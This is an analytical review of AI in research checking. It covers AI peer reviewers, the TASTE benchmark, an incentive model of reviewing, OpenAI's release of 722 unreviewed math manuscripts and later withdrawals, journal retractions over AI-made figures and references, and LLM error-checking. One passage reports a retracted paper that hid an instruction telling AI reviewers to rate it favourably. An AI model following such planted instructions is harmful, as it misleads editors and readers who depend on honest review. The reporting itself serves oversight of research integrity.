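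An obvious response is to let language models do some of the reviewing, which referees have done for a while, sometimes without permission. The evidence on how well this works is mixed, and most of it concerns the models' judgement rather than their ability to find specific errors.

Wording influences AI reviewers too much. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which rewriting a paper's rhetoric while keeping its reported content the same changed the scores that AI reviewers gave it. Good writing can surely sway human referees too, but an author can test fifty phrasings of the same paper on a model in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a human referee. In tests, AI reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers, sometimes despite having raised concerns about integrity.

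AI reviewers also seem to weigh criteria differently from human experts. In work that Liu and colleagues summarise, off-the-shelf models focused on technical validity and gave less weight than experts to whether a paper was new. A study of 139 Austrian grant proposals found that human panels were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was not. A focus on technical validity might even help catch flawed papers, if the model can tell valid work from invalid.

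*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly. The paper asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a choice as correct if it matched the preference of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human expert. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the 60 per cent is only weak evidence of skill.

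When researchers scored the proposals alone, they agreed with other researchers only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Keeping only the judgements that people held with strong confidence raised agreement to 68 per cent, and keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores raised it to 77 per cent. The models had no discussion partner. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected to the conclusion that models do worse than human researchers, and the research team conceded that it might be fairer to say models do worse than *pairs* of researchers after a discussion.

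In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. These models are much stronger than their predecessors at most other things, so TASTE scores do not simply rise with general ability. The test may measure real judgement that models lack, or the shared habits of a small group of researchers, which a model has no particular reason to reproduce.

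None of these comparisons involved finding a mistake in a finished paper. The result most relevant to peer review is that researchers in TASTE who judged merit without discussing it first agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Referees normally work the same way, reading alone and scoring a paper before any discussion.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

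Liu and colleagues argue that the problems with authors and the problems with reviewers make each other worse, and they use a model from evolutionary game theory to show how. In such a model, people gradually switch to whatever behavior benefits them more, which depends on what everybody else is doing.

Authors choose between *acceptance-oriented* research, which they design to score well in review, and *exploratory* research, which takes more resources and may go unrecognised. Reviewers choose between *careful* review and *proxy* review, which relies on signs of merit that are easy to check, such as a complete-looking set of experiments. Humans and AI tools can follow any of these strategies.

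In the main example an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 to produce and exploratory work costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45 per cent of acceptance-oriented papers and 65 per cent of exploratory ones, and proxy reviewers do the reverse. If *y* is the share of reviews that are proxy reviews, an author can expect to gain

- 0.35 + 0.2*y* from an acceptance-oriented paper;
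- 0.45 − 0.2*y* from an exploratory one.

| Share of proxy reviews | Gain from acceptance-oriented work | Gain from exploratory work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Authors start to switch to work aimed at acceptance once proxy reviews pass a quarter of the total, when about three in four reviews are still careful. They switch this early because such work takes less effort, so it can be worth doing even if it is no more likely to be accepted.

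Acceptance-oriented papers are quick to produce, so as more authors switch to writing them, reviewers have more work and are more tempted to take shortcuts. If *x* is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work, a reviewer's advantage from taking the shortcut is −0.2 + 0.4*x*, which is positive when more than half of the authors have switched.

Together, these rules produce two stable outcomes. In one, all authors do exploratory work and all reviewers read carefully, and in the other none do. Which outcome a community reaches depends on where it starts and on whether authors or reviewers adjust faster. In the bad outcome, nobody gains by changing alone, because an author who returns to exploratory work faces reviewers who rely on proxies and mostly reject it, and a reviewer who returns to careful reading gets papers for which skimming works better.

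The venue accepts 65 per cent of papers in both outcomes, so the number of publications does not change and the damage would be hard to see from outside. If an exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39, a loss of 40 per cent.

### How far the argument holds

Liu and colleagues say they chose these numbers for illustration, so the model can't show whether a field such as machine learning is heading for the bad outcome. It does list the conditions that have to hold for that outcome to occur, and there is evidence for some of them.

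One condition is that reviewers who rely on proxies for quality favour work designed to be accepted more than careful reviewers do. The studies on rhetoric and novelty support this, since scores and selections moved in the expected direction, but they don't show that authors gave up exploratory research in response.

A heavier load plausibly makes reviewers less careful, but the ICLR figures don't settle whether it does. The conference still collected almost four reviews per paper, so the number of reviews kept up with submissions, but this count doesn't show how closely anybody read. Extra papers need not make reviewers less careful if a venue recruits more reviewers or if claims become easier to verify. When Liu and colleagues removed the effect of workload from the model, both of the starting points they tested moved to careful review.

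The loss depends on the value assumed for acceptance-oriented papers. If they are worth 1.2 instead of 0.6, authors and reviewers behave exactly as before, but science is better off, with 0.78 per submission. The higher value isn't absurd, since a paper designed to satisfy referees may include the extra controls they always ask for.

The model also leaves out everything that happens after acceptance. Authors in the model face no penalty when a published paper turns out to be wrong, so reputation, corrections and retractions don't influence them. This omission is less serious than it sounds, because journals retract only a very small share of papers, typically years after publication.

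The model is weaker on what "careful" reviewing means. The BMJ reviewers were volunteers who had three weeks for each paper and knew they were in a study, and they still missed about 70 per cent of the major errors. Even if every reviewer read carefully, journals would still publish many flawed papers. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how review could get worse than why it fails now.

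Suppose AI lets acceptance-oriented authors write two papers in the time that exploratory authors need for one. Even if every review is careful, the acceptance-oriented authors now gain 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 per period, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory authors, so the good outcome is no longer stable. A cap like arXiv's addresses this part of the problem, though two papers a month is far above what most researchers wrote before they had AI.

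The remedies in the model are demanding. With the illustrative numbers, a venue would have to guarantee careful outside assessment for more than 75 per cent of submissions to be sure of avoiding the bad outcome. Paying for careful reviews also works if the payment is large enough, and the payment can be temporary. When 80 per cent of authors and reviewers had already adopted the bad habits, paying for 43 of the model's time units was enough. When the payment stopped sooner, the bad habits came back.

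## Mathematical manuscripts withdrawn after release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that had not been peer reviewed. An unreleased internal model produced them, and they credit "OpenAI" without naming any human author. A day later the company withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 others.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, then selected and combined the outputs into 372 families, each built around one problem. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, a family can contain a main claim, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

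According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the manuscripts claim to fully solve 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to solve special cases of another 27 per cent. In 78 families the main result is a counterexample. Some of the problems are famous. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Another proves that two large *n*-by-*n* matrices can be multiplied in at most about *n*^2.25 steps, but gives no procedure for doing so.

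*From Solvers to Research* argues that neither the number of families nor the number of manuscripts gives the model's success rate, because OpenAI chose what went into the catalogue. Leech and colleagues, however, treat roughly 9 per cent (372 divided by 4,000) as the success rate and compare it with a 45 per cent rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean. For the rest, readers had only the text. In the repository's README file, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI described the manuscripts as being at different stages of verification and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the families, reports that OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs gave the review status as "unchecked".

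Readers also learned little about how the model had found the proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* summarizes the model's reasoning for ten results. It puts the average computing used per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate to cost between $100 and $1,000.

Some of the papers also depend on one another. A 62-page manuscript presents a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If, for illustration, each of three such papers had an independent 90 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all three were sound would be 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

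### One wrong sign

The three withdrawn papers concerned Weil classes, Kuga–Satake correspondences and products of K3 surfaces, all topics connected with the Hodge conjecture. The conjecture concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, often in many dimensions. Topologists assign each shape a collection of *classes*, which roughly record how lower-dimensional pieces can sit inside it. Some classes come from smaller shapes also defined by polynomial equations. The conjecture is that every class passing a certain analytic test comes from a combination of these smaller shapes. Weil classes pass the test, but it is hard to prove that they come from smaller shapes. One of the withdrawn papers claimed to prove this for a family of eight-dimensional shapes.

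OpenAI announced the withdrawal of three manuscripts in the repository's revision history. An error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two needed, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

1. Geometers attach a sign, +1 or −1, to many of the objects they work with, for instance to record an orientation. The choice is partly arbitrary, so an author fixes a convention and then has to keep to it.
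2. At one point the manuscript gave a sign as +1. Under the convention it had adopted, the sign should have been −1.
3. The sign entered a count that had to come to zero. As an invented example, contributions of 4 and −4 cancel, but if the 4 should have been −4, the total is −8.
4. The proof then relied on a classical theorem that applies only when the count is zero. With the correct sign the count was not zero, so the theorem could not be used.
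5. Without the theorem, nothing justified the construction, and the two dependent papers lost their support as well.

This sign error invalidated the proof because it changed whether a number was zero, and the proof had no other way to reach its conclusion. Many sign errors are harmless, which can be because only the size of the final answer matters or because a second error cancels the first.

The classical theorem is still correct, and the failure does not show that the three papers' main claims are false. A theorem that guarantees a construction when a count is zero does not rule out other constructions when the count is non-zero. OpenAI withdrew the proofs, and the claims remain open.

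The mistake would be easy to miss because +1 looks as natural as −1. To find it, a reader has to rederive the sign from the convention, much as Schwartz had to rederive a formula to find the worst error in Claude's physics draft.

The withdrawal took less than 24 hours, whereas journals typically take more than two years to retract a paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair to journals, because OpenAI was both author and host and had no editor to persuade. Still, a fast withdrawal helps by leaving other mathematicians little time to build on the result.

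### The fourteen revisions

金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the kinds of change that OpenAI made to the 14 revised manuscripts. From most to least serious, they are probably these:

- Corrected statements. The theorem as first published was wrong, or at least not what the authors should have claimed. Anyone who had already used it needs to check whether the corrected version is still enough.
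- Repaired proofs. The claim stands, but the published argument for it did not work or had a gap.
- Clearer assumptions and dependencies. This can be a matter of wording. It can also be more serious, if a reader could have applied the theorem in a case that it doesn't cover or relied on it without knowing that it needed another unchecked paper.
- An outdated citation, which OpenAI corrected in one place.

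Leech and colleagues reasonably call repairs like these normal in frontier mathematics, since mathematicians often circulate preprints partly so that colleagues will find the gaps.

OpenAI had also misjudged a proof earlier in the year. In February, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research as a test called First Proof. According to Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts judged about five of the OpenAI model's solutions correct. OpenAI had initially thought another attempt was likely correct, but changed its assessment after criticism from experts and the wider community.

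### What happened to the other manuscripts

The three withdrawals and 14 revisions date from the first days after the release, when few people could have read more than a handful of the papers. These counts don't establish an error rate, because nobody had checked the remaining manuscripts to a common standard. The list of problems was almost certainly incomplete. In November, Liu reported that an automated reviewer had found mistakes in each of 11 preprints from the release.

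Some of the most prominent results look more secure than they did in October. Outside researchers have since re-proved the bound on matrix multiplication, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

Other claims now follow from stronger theorems. One manuscript without a Lean proof claimed that Kakeya sets in four-dimensional space, which contain a line segment in every direction, always have dimension four. On 26 October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, and a Lean version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That theorem implies the Kakeya result in every dimension. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. This rules out zeros with real part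 above 7/8.

Proving a stronger theorem shows that the weaker statement is true, but not that the original proof was correct. The October manuscript on Kakeya sets could still contain an error, so a mathematician who wanted to use one of its lemmas would have to check that lemma separately. For most of the 372 problems, no one has since proved a stronger theorem.

### An objection that was itself withdrawn

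OpenAI's previous large release, announced on 1 August 2026, had fewer results and more checking. It contained ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. People had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and all ten main results had Lean proofs.

Two outside researchers soon objected that a condition in one of the manuscripts was the reverse of what the proof needed, and they proposed a repair. They later withdrew the objection. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain what went wrong in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*.

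The proof concerns a game that two players play in *n* simultaneous rounds. It aims to show that they are unlikely to win every round, even if they share quantum-entangled particles. One lemma builds up a set *D* of rounds, one round at a time. Its condition is that, if the players have won every round in *D*, their average chance of losing a remaining round exceeds some number δ:

1/(*n* − |*D*|) × Σ P(lose round *i*, given wins in all of *D*) > δ,

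where the sum runs over the rounds outside *D*.

When an average exceeds δ, at least one of its terms does too, so some remaining round has a chance of loss above δ. Adding that round to *D* multiplies the chance of winning every round in *D* by less than 1 − δ. After *k* such additions, the chance is below (1 − δ)^*k*, which is about 12 per cent when δ = 0.1 and *k* = 20.

In the manuscript, the symbol for losing a round is the symbol for winning it with a bar on top. The software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be that the players' chance of *winning* a remaining round exceeds δ, which gives no such bound. The criticism was plausible for the altered formula, and one could even have built a counterexample to that formula. But the typeset page showed the bar, so the objection did not apply to what OpenAI had written. Accounts that still list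 this as an error in an OpenAI proof are out of date.

The episode is a false alarm with an unusually clear cause. A language model could easily make the same error, because many automated checkers also read extracted text, where a lost bar, minus sign or index can make a correct line wrong.

Sienicki and Sienicki then examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error remaining in any main result. This does not show that all the results are correct, because several reviewers had checked only part of an argument. Two reviewers disagreed about the proof of a volume inequality. One asked for minor changes, and the other asked for a major revision because some analytic steps were too compressed for an outsider to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki class that proof as incompletely verified rather than wrong.

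Their findings provide little evidence about the October release, which had far more manuscripts to check and no Lean proof for most of its main results.

### When the answer was already known

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He later deleted the post. Olson (2025) explains in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had found existing answers online.

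The website that collects Erdős's problems had listed these as open, which meant only that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs it, knew of no solution. Finding a forgotten proof in an old paper is useful and improves a list of open problems, but it was a mistake to announce these proofs as new.

The mathematics here could be entirely correct, unlike in the withdrawn manuscripts of 2026, and only a literature search would have revealed the problem. Even a Lean proof doesn't reveal this kind of problem. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which another AI system formalized in Lean. Liu notes that one of them, Problem 397, had been a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

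The October 2026 release has some of the same problems. Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" among 11 patterns that recur in the 38 families surveyed. The survey relied on AI readings and an incomplete literature search, so its judgements of novelty are provisional and it may well have missed other rediscoveries.

### Who does the checking

Three weeks before the October release, the mathematician Henry Cohn objected to releasing AI proofs that nobody has checked or properly explained (*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, 2026). *Technical debt* is a software term for the future work that programmers create when they take a shortcut. Cohn argues that in mathematics, the people who take the shortcut are often not the ones who have to do that work.

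Cohn argues that a solution is valuable mainly for the understanding it gives other mathematicians, who may have to work hard to absorb it. Authors normally do some of that work for them by explaining their results. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems to invite fruitful research, and in return they expect whoever solves one to help others understand the solution.

According to Cohn, AI models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs are often messy, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary calculation, so even a correct one can be slow and unpleasant to work through. The mathematicians who do this work get less credit than the original solver, so a company that releases many unchecked proofs can claim the solutions and leave most of the unrewarded work to others.

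The October release would take far longer to check than it took to generate. At three hours each, 372 results took about 1,100 hours of model time, not counting failed attempts. Checking all 722 manuscripts would take one expert about 28 years at two weeks per manuscript, which seems optimistic when some run to nearly 200 pages.

Nobody has to read the manuscripts, but some people will have reason to check them. Someone who later solves one of the 372 problems will need to know whether OpenAI's manuscript already had a valid proof, and someone who wants to use its theorem will need to know whether it is true. An unchecked manuscript may also discourage people from working on a problem that is still open.

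People can create this kind of debt too. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which the wider mathematical community has never been able to fully understand. But a proof like that takes a person years to write, while a model can produce hundreds of manuscripts in far less time.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further and argue that mass releases guarantee that human readers won't keep up with separating signal from noise. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. "Guarantee" seems too strong, given that OpenAI acknowledged a fatal sign error within a day and outsiders re-proved the matrix result within weeks. Still, a new bound on matrix multiplication was always going to attract readers. Xie also chose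 the 38 families for the prominence of their problems, and the less famous ones may wait much longer for a careful reader.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group founded in September 2026 to protect mathematics as a human activity, objected to the release itself. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the group wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work, called the release "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The statement, which Terence Tao reposted on his blog, does not mention errors, so the objection would apply even if all 722 manuscripts were correct.

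The association also accused OpenAI of ignoring its advisers. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about publication, and the group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed other recommendations but not this one, and defended continued testing as a way to develop tools for science faster.

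An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts, according to 金融界. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good precedent for that view. Referees found a serious gap after he announced the proof in 1993, and he and Richard Taylor closed it the following year. The corrected proof is now accepted.

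But the precedent doesn't answer Cohn's point. Correcting mistakes quickly once somebody points them out does not reduce the work of finding them. Wiles had spent years on one proof, a few referees examined it closely, and Wiles then did much of the repair work. OpenAI's readers had hundreds of manuscripts to read and could not question the model that had written them.

OpenAI has offered to take on some of the work of checking and explaining its results. In its announcement, it promised better citations and exposition in future releases, more Lean proofs for this one, and money for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can work through the major results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes OpenAI's mathematical advisers as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". More Lean proofs would leave people with less to check, although they would still need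 to compare each formal statement with the paper. The workshops could help with explanation, but they would probably concentrate on the famous results, which already get the most attention.

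## Published papers retracted over AI-made content

The wrong sign in OpenAI's manuscripts was easy to miss, but readers needed no expertise to notice the faults behind the best-known journal retractions over AI-made content.

### Figures that make no sense

On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a paper on sperm stem cells that included a drawing of a rat with a penis taller than its body. The drawing's labels included "testtomcels" and "Dissisilcied". Three diagrams of signalling pathways looked more normal at first, but their labels were also gibberish. The authors credited the pictures to Midjourney, an image generator, according to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*. The journal allowed such images if authors disclosed the tool and checked the result for accuracy.

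Readers shared the figures on social media and complained to the journal, which retracted the paper three days after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Frontiers Editorial Office, 2024), cites concerns about the AI-generated figures and a failure to meet the journal's standards, but does not identify a false claim in the text.

The publisher admitted in *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024) that one peer reviewer had objected to the figures and asked for revisions. The authors never responded, and the journal published the paper anyway. A reviewer in the United States told the news site Motherboard that they had assessed only the science and that the decision about the figure was up to Frontiers.

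A similar case followed on 19 November 2025, when *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, published a paper proposing a machine-learning method for diagnosing autism. Its first figure showed a parent fused to a slab of concrete, a bicycle with an impossible seat and the label "Factor Fexcectorn". Readers flagged the paper on PubPeer, a website for commenting on published papers. After nine days the editor added a warning to the article, according to Emory University's *Medical Frymbial*. The journal had retracted the paper by 8 December, when the preprint server Research Square replaced its own copy with *WITHDRAWN* (2025).

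This time the reviewers seem to have missed the figure. Rafal Marszalek, the journal's editor-in-chief, told the newsletter nobreakthroughs for its article *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* that two independent reviewers had supported acceptance after two rounds of review. He blamed human error in the editorial handling. A reviewer may have mentioned the figure, but the reports are confidential. The author did not answer the newsletter's questions, so the figure itself is the only evidence that AI made it, though it is hard to think of another explanation.

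Both figures were illustrations rather than evidence, and a paper with an absurd illustration can still have a sound analysis. Nick Erickson, who is listed on the public pages of the model used in the autism paper, told nobreakthroughs after a brief look that the paper misnamed the model and recommended it for large datasets, for which it is unsuitable. Erickson still thought the model was a reasonable choice for the paper's dataset of 120 samples. Marszalek cited concerns about the methodology as well as the figure, but did not say what they were.

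The figure also led some commenters to suspect that several of the references might not exist, but the newsletter's author looked those up and found them all. According to Emory University, PubPeer commenters also complained that many citations did not support the passages they were attached to, which takes longer to check than whether a reference exists.

Elisabeth Bik, who specialises in finding manipulated images in journals, argued that if illustrations as botched as the rat pass review so easily, more realistic ones have probably been published already. The autism paper supports this argument better than the rat does, because a reviewer did object to the rat. Two reviewers read the autism paper twice and let "Factor Fexcectorn" through, so they would be unlikely to catch a more realistic fake.

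### An altered photograph

By 1 May 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had retracted a short report published on 18 April, after the authors acknowledged altering its photograph with AI. The report described an 87-year-old man whose lungs were damaged in a forest fire, and the photograph showed black casts taken from his airways. The retraction was the journal's first since 2020, according to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026).

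The authors told Futurism for its article *Not Following the Rulers* that they had only straightened an angled ruler beside the specimen to make the image look better. They declined to give Futurism the original photograph, saying the journal already had it. If their account is right, the medical finding is unaffected. One commenter at Retraction Watch thought it looked like an honest mistake and wondered whether a correction with the unmodified photograph would have been enough.

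There is reason to be stricter with this picture than with the rat. The photograph was the main evidence in the report, and an image generator used to move a ruler may also redraw other parts of the picture. Readers can't tell whether it did without comparing the published version with the original file.

### References that do not exist

A language model can invent a reference with plausible authors, a real journal and a sensible title. The reference looks like any other in the list, but anyone who looks for the paper will find that it doesn't exist. Researchers have begun to survey the literature for such references by computer.

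In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on AI in the pharmaceutical industry, about eight months after publication, because some of its references did not exist. The retraction also concerned manipulation of peer review. Retraction Watch reported that the journal's investigation found the sole author, a high-school student, had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified the references before submission. The paper argued that biased algorithms can worsen inequities in health care, which could well be true despite the nonexistent references.

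This case is unusually clear because the retraction notice describes how the author used AI. Often the only evidence is odd wording, which can be misleading. Sage's *Journal of X-Ray Science and Technology* had to correct one of its retraction notices, apparently because someone had overlooked that such wording is older than language models. The retracted paper dated from February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and contained phrases such as "cardiovascular breakdown" for heart failure. According to Retraction Watch, these "tortured phrases" come from swapping in synonyms to get copied text past plagiarism detectors.

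Whether a reference is wrong, whether AI produced it and whether the author committed misconduct are separate questions. In July 2026 somebody anonymously alleged that *The AI Paradox*, a recent book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, contained invented references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and attributed the problems to "ordinary editing mistakes". The university referred the case to Sweden's national board for research misconduct, which dismissed it (Retraction Watch, *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use*, 2026).

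Swedish law defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism that a researcher commits intentionally or through gross negligence. A mistaken reference does not necessarily meet that definition, whether or not AI was involved. Anyone can check a reference by looking it up, but a finding of misconduct also depends on how the mistake came about. Journals can retract a paper without establishing this.

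### An instruction to AI reviewers

In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The paper contained a hidden instruction for AI systems to review it favourably. According to Retraction Watch, Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, had found the instruction in a preprint while searching for this kind of manipulation. The publisher said it retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies (Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026).

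Such an instruction can influence a review only if the referee gives the manuscript to a language model. A referee who reads the paper without one would probably never see it. The retraction was for an attempt to rig the review, so it isn't evidence that the paper's results are wrong or that AI wrote any of it.

### Faults in the data and the analysis

Journals also retracted papers in 2025 and 2026 for faults that readers could not see at a glance. The most prominent of these papers was a *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, published in May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, another Springer Nature journal. It pooled 51 studies of students who had or had not used ChatGPT. It reported a "large positive" effect on learning, which some commentators took as among the strongest evidence yet that such tools help in classrooms, according to Computing's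 *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway re-examined a study claiming that AI helps students learn. They found that it included dubious studies and had mistakes in its analysis, and they asked for a retraction. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026, about eleven months after publication, citing discrepancies that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. Springer Nature confirmed that the retraction was largely due to the two researchers' efforts, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

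A reader of a meta-analysis sees one combined number and a list of sources. A study that should have been excluded contributes to that number just as a good one does, and people can find the mistake only by reading the original studies.

A flawed dataset can introduce the same fault into many papers. Springer Nature began to retract or remove nearly 40 publications that used neural networks trained on a dataset of children's faces downloaded from autism websites. Nobody had documented that the children labelled as autistic had a diagnosis, or that they or their parents had consented. A network trained on these pictures might sort them accurately by label without having learned anything about autism. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* identified at least 90 publications that cite some version of the dataset.

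The publisher JMIR retracted a paper that had used deep learning to predict autism from common genetic variants, citing analytical errors among its reasons (*Retraction*, JMIR Editorial Office, 2025).

Sometimes authors find the fault themselves. In 2024 *Science* published a study in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20 per cent. The authors later discovered inconsistencies in their dataset, which outsiders would have had a hard time finding from the article alone, and *Science* issued an expression of concern. Retraction Watch reported that the authors say their findings hold up in a reanalysis.

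All these papers studied AI or used it as a method, but there is no evidence that an AI system wrote them or made their mistakes. They are examples of how hidden errors are found in research generally. In each case where it is known how the errors were found, somebody went back to the underlying studies or data.

### Papers about AI and papers made with AI

Counts of "AI-related" retractions often mix papers about AI with AI-generated ones. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026), a study from the Arabian Gulf University in Bahrain, examined 335 retracted articles that had AI, machine learning or a related technique as their main subject or method, whether or not their authors had used AI to write them.

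The opening of the study nevertheless discusses ChatGPT, AI-written text and undisclosed use of AI tools, so a reader could easily take the 335 articles for cases of AI misuse. Most probably are not. The largest group, 148 articles, appeared in 2022, and ChatGPT was not available until the end of November that year. The reasons in the retraction notices point the same way:

| Reason in the retraction notice | Articles |
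|---|---|
| Compromised peer review or editorial handling | 164 |
| A list of possible problems, without specifying which applied | 127 |
| Plagiarism | 35 |
| Falsified or manipulated data, statistical errors or doubtful reliability | 7 |
| Authors' admitted use of AI in preparing the article | 2 |

Some articles count in more than one row, and a few retracted for other reasons, such as copyright disputes, are left out. Only two of the 335 notices (0.6 per cent) record that the authors admitted using AI to prepare the article. More of the articles may have been prepared with AI, since authors don't always admit it and many notices are vague. But the study mainly documents corrupted peer review in a fashionable field. About 82 per cent of the articles with available information had appeared in special issues, which journals often leave to guest editors. Almost half of the retractions came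 in 2023, when Wiley's clean-up of Hindawi's journals pushed up retractions of all kinds.

The median time from publication to retraction was 550 days (about 1.5 years), ranging from 41 days to more than seven years. That is faster than the typical 2.4 years for retractions in general, but the 550-day median is probably too low. The search ended in April 2025, so it could include an article from 2022 only if the journal had retracted it within about three years. Articles that take longer to retract are missing and would raise the median.

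Articles that took longer to be retracted had collected more citations (a correlation of 0.4). Authors requested the retraction themselves in only five cases.

### Why the known cases are mostly obvious ones

Journals seem to have acted faster when the problem took less work to see. They retracted the two papers with absurd figures, which anyone could spot, in three days and in less than three weeks. Retraction took about eight months for the paper with non-existent references and nearly a year for the meta-analysis, which someone had to check against its sources. These are only a few cases, and public ridicule surely hurried the editors too, though the most obvious mistakes are also the most likely to attract it.

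A specialist in mathematics education who was tired of spam from journals answered one invitation with a deliberately meaningless manuscript about pregnancy cravings for prime numbers. ChatGPT generated the entire manuscript. The journal published it, and the specialist revealed the hoax in a guest post for Retraction Watch.

Retraction counts can greatly overstate how common visible flaws are among flawed papers. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 AI-generated papers are flawed. The flaw is visible on the page in 100 of them and hidden in the data or analysis in the other 900. If journals retract half of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, they will retract 50 papers for visible flaws and nine for hidden ones. Visible flaws then account for 85 per cent of the retractions but only 10 per cent of the flawed papers.

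If 100 papers had hidden flaws instead of 900, retractions would fall only from 59 to 51, even though there would be 800 fewer flawed papers. The retractions so far are therefore compatible with hidden errors being rare or very common.

Retractions that combine proven AI use with a hidden error are also hard to find because undisclosed AI use usually comes to light through visible errors, such as a garbled label or a reference to a nonexistent paper. If Schwartz had submitted Claude's three-day physics draft without mentioning the model, and a reader had later found the wrong formula, the journal would probably have retracted the paper for a calculation error. The paper would then not have appeared in any count of AI-related retractions.

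## Searching a paper for errors with language models

A language model can read a manuscript and list its possible errors for well under a dollar. Some of these lists contain real mistakes that authors and referees missed, but they also contain false ones, and an expert needs time to rule out each one. A useful check therefore has to catch many flawed papers while rejecting very few sound ones.

### Asking for a verdict

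The simplest method is to give a model the whole argument and ask whether it is correct. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using mathematical solutions that people had already labelled valid or invalid. Their hardest set contains 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to research problems from First Proof, the test on which OpenAI misjudged one of its own proofs. They used weak models, mainly OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to imitate cases where the research is beyond the checker's ability.

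Nie and colleagues count a valid solution as "positive", so their *true negative rate* (TNR) is a check's catch rate, the share of invalid solutions it rejects. Their *false negative rate* (FNR) is its false-alarm rate, the share of valid solutions it rejects. They cap the false-alarm rate, usually at 5 per cent, and look for the check with the highest catch rate under that cap.

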